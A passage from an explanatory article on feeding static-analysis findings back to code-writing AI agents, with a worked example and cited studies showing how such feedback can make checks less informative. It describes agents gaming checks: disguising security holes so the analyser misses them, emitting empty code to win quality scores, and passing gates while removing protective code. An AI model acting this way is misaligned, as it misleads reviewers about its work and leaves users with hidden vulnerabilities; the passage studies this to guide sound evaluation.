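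This limits how much a project can gain by choosing among several patches by their findings. Sampling worked well in Kadam's trial, where a model wrote whole programs with dozens of findings per 1,000 lines. Two passing patches of a few lines each will often tie on findings, so the project has to choose between them on other grounds.

### What a clean report is worth after feedback

An invented example shows how feedback can improve code while making the check less informative. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, 40 of which contain a security hole. The analyser reports a finding in 30 of those 40, and a false alarm in 10 of the 60 sound programs:

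| | Finding reported | Clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hole | 30 | 10 |
| Sound | 10 | 50 |

A program with a clean report has a 17% chance (10 in 60) of containing a hole. The agent then revises the 40 reported programs until the analyser finds nothing. It closes 15 of the 30 holes and rewrites the other 15 in a form that the analyser's rules don't detect. All 100 programs now have clean reports, but 25 still contain holes.

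The code is better, since the number of holes has fallen from 40 to 25. But a program with a clean report now has a 25% chance of containing a hole, up from 17%, and the reports no longer help a reviewer decide which programs to read first. Anyone who judged the agent by the reports would also conclude that it had removed every hole, when it had closed fewer than half.

This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Kadam's review collects real examples. In one study, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that satisfied CodeQL. In another, practically empty output earned a perfect maintainability score. In a third, a model trained only to score well on quality learned to write empty code or comments. A fourth study repeatedly asked a model to improve secure programs, and adding an analyser as a gate raised the rate of hidden security damage from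 12.5% to 20.8%. The analyser had rules against dangerous code but couldn't detect when protective code was removed.

Choosing answers by a check can make the check less reliable, even if the model never sees the results. The more answers there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one passes the visible examples and has few findings but is wrong. In Kadam's trial, both Gemma models' scores on HumanEval+'s hidden tests fell as the number of samples grew. Goel and colleagues ran the same risk when they deleted every block that wasn't needed to pass the available tests, which broke about one working patch in nine.

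Existing tests are safer to use as feedback than quality findings, provided that the agent can't edit the tests or write code that recognises their inputs and returns the expected answers. Under those conditions, the agent has to preserve the behaviour that a test covers in order to pass it, whereas it can often remove a quality finding by writing the same fault in another way.

To learn whether feedback has improved the code, a project needs a measure that was not used in the feedback, such as hidden tests, simulated attacks or a person's review of a sample of the edits. A second analyser is a separate measure only if it checks for different things. In Kadam's trial, the maintainability findings came from SonarQube, but SonarQube also imported reports from the analysers used for the feedback, so its counts partly repeated their findings.

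The drawback of keeping a measure separate is that the agent can't learn from its results. In BOBA-Bench, agents did better when they could see the tests for earlier requests. A project can show the agent its existing tests and hold back a few written for the new feature. If the agent then sees the results of the held-back tests and revises its edit, those tests have become feedback too, and the project needs new ones to judge the revision.
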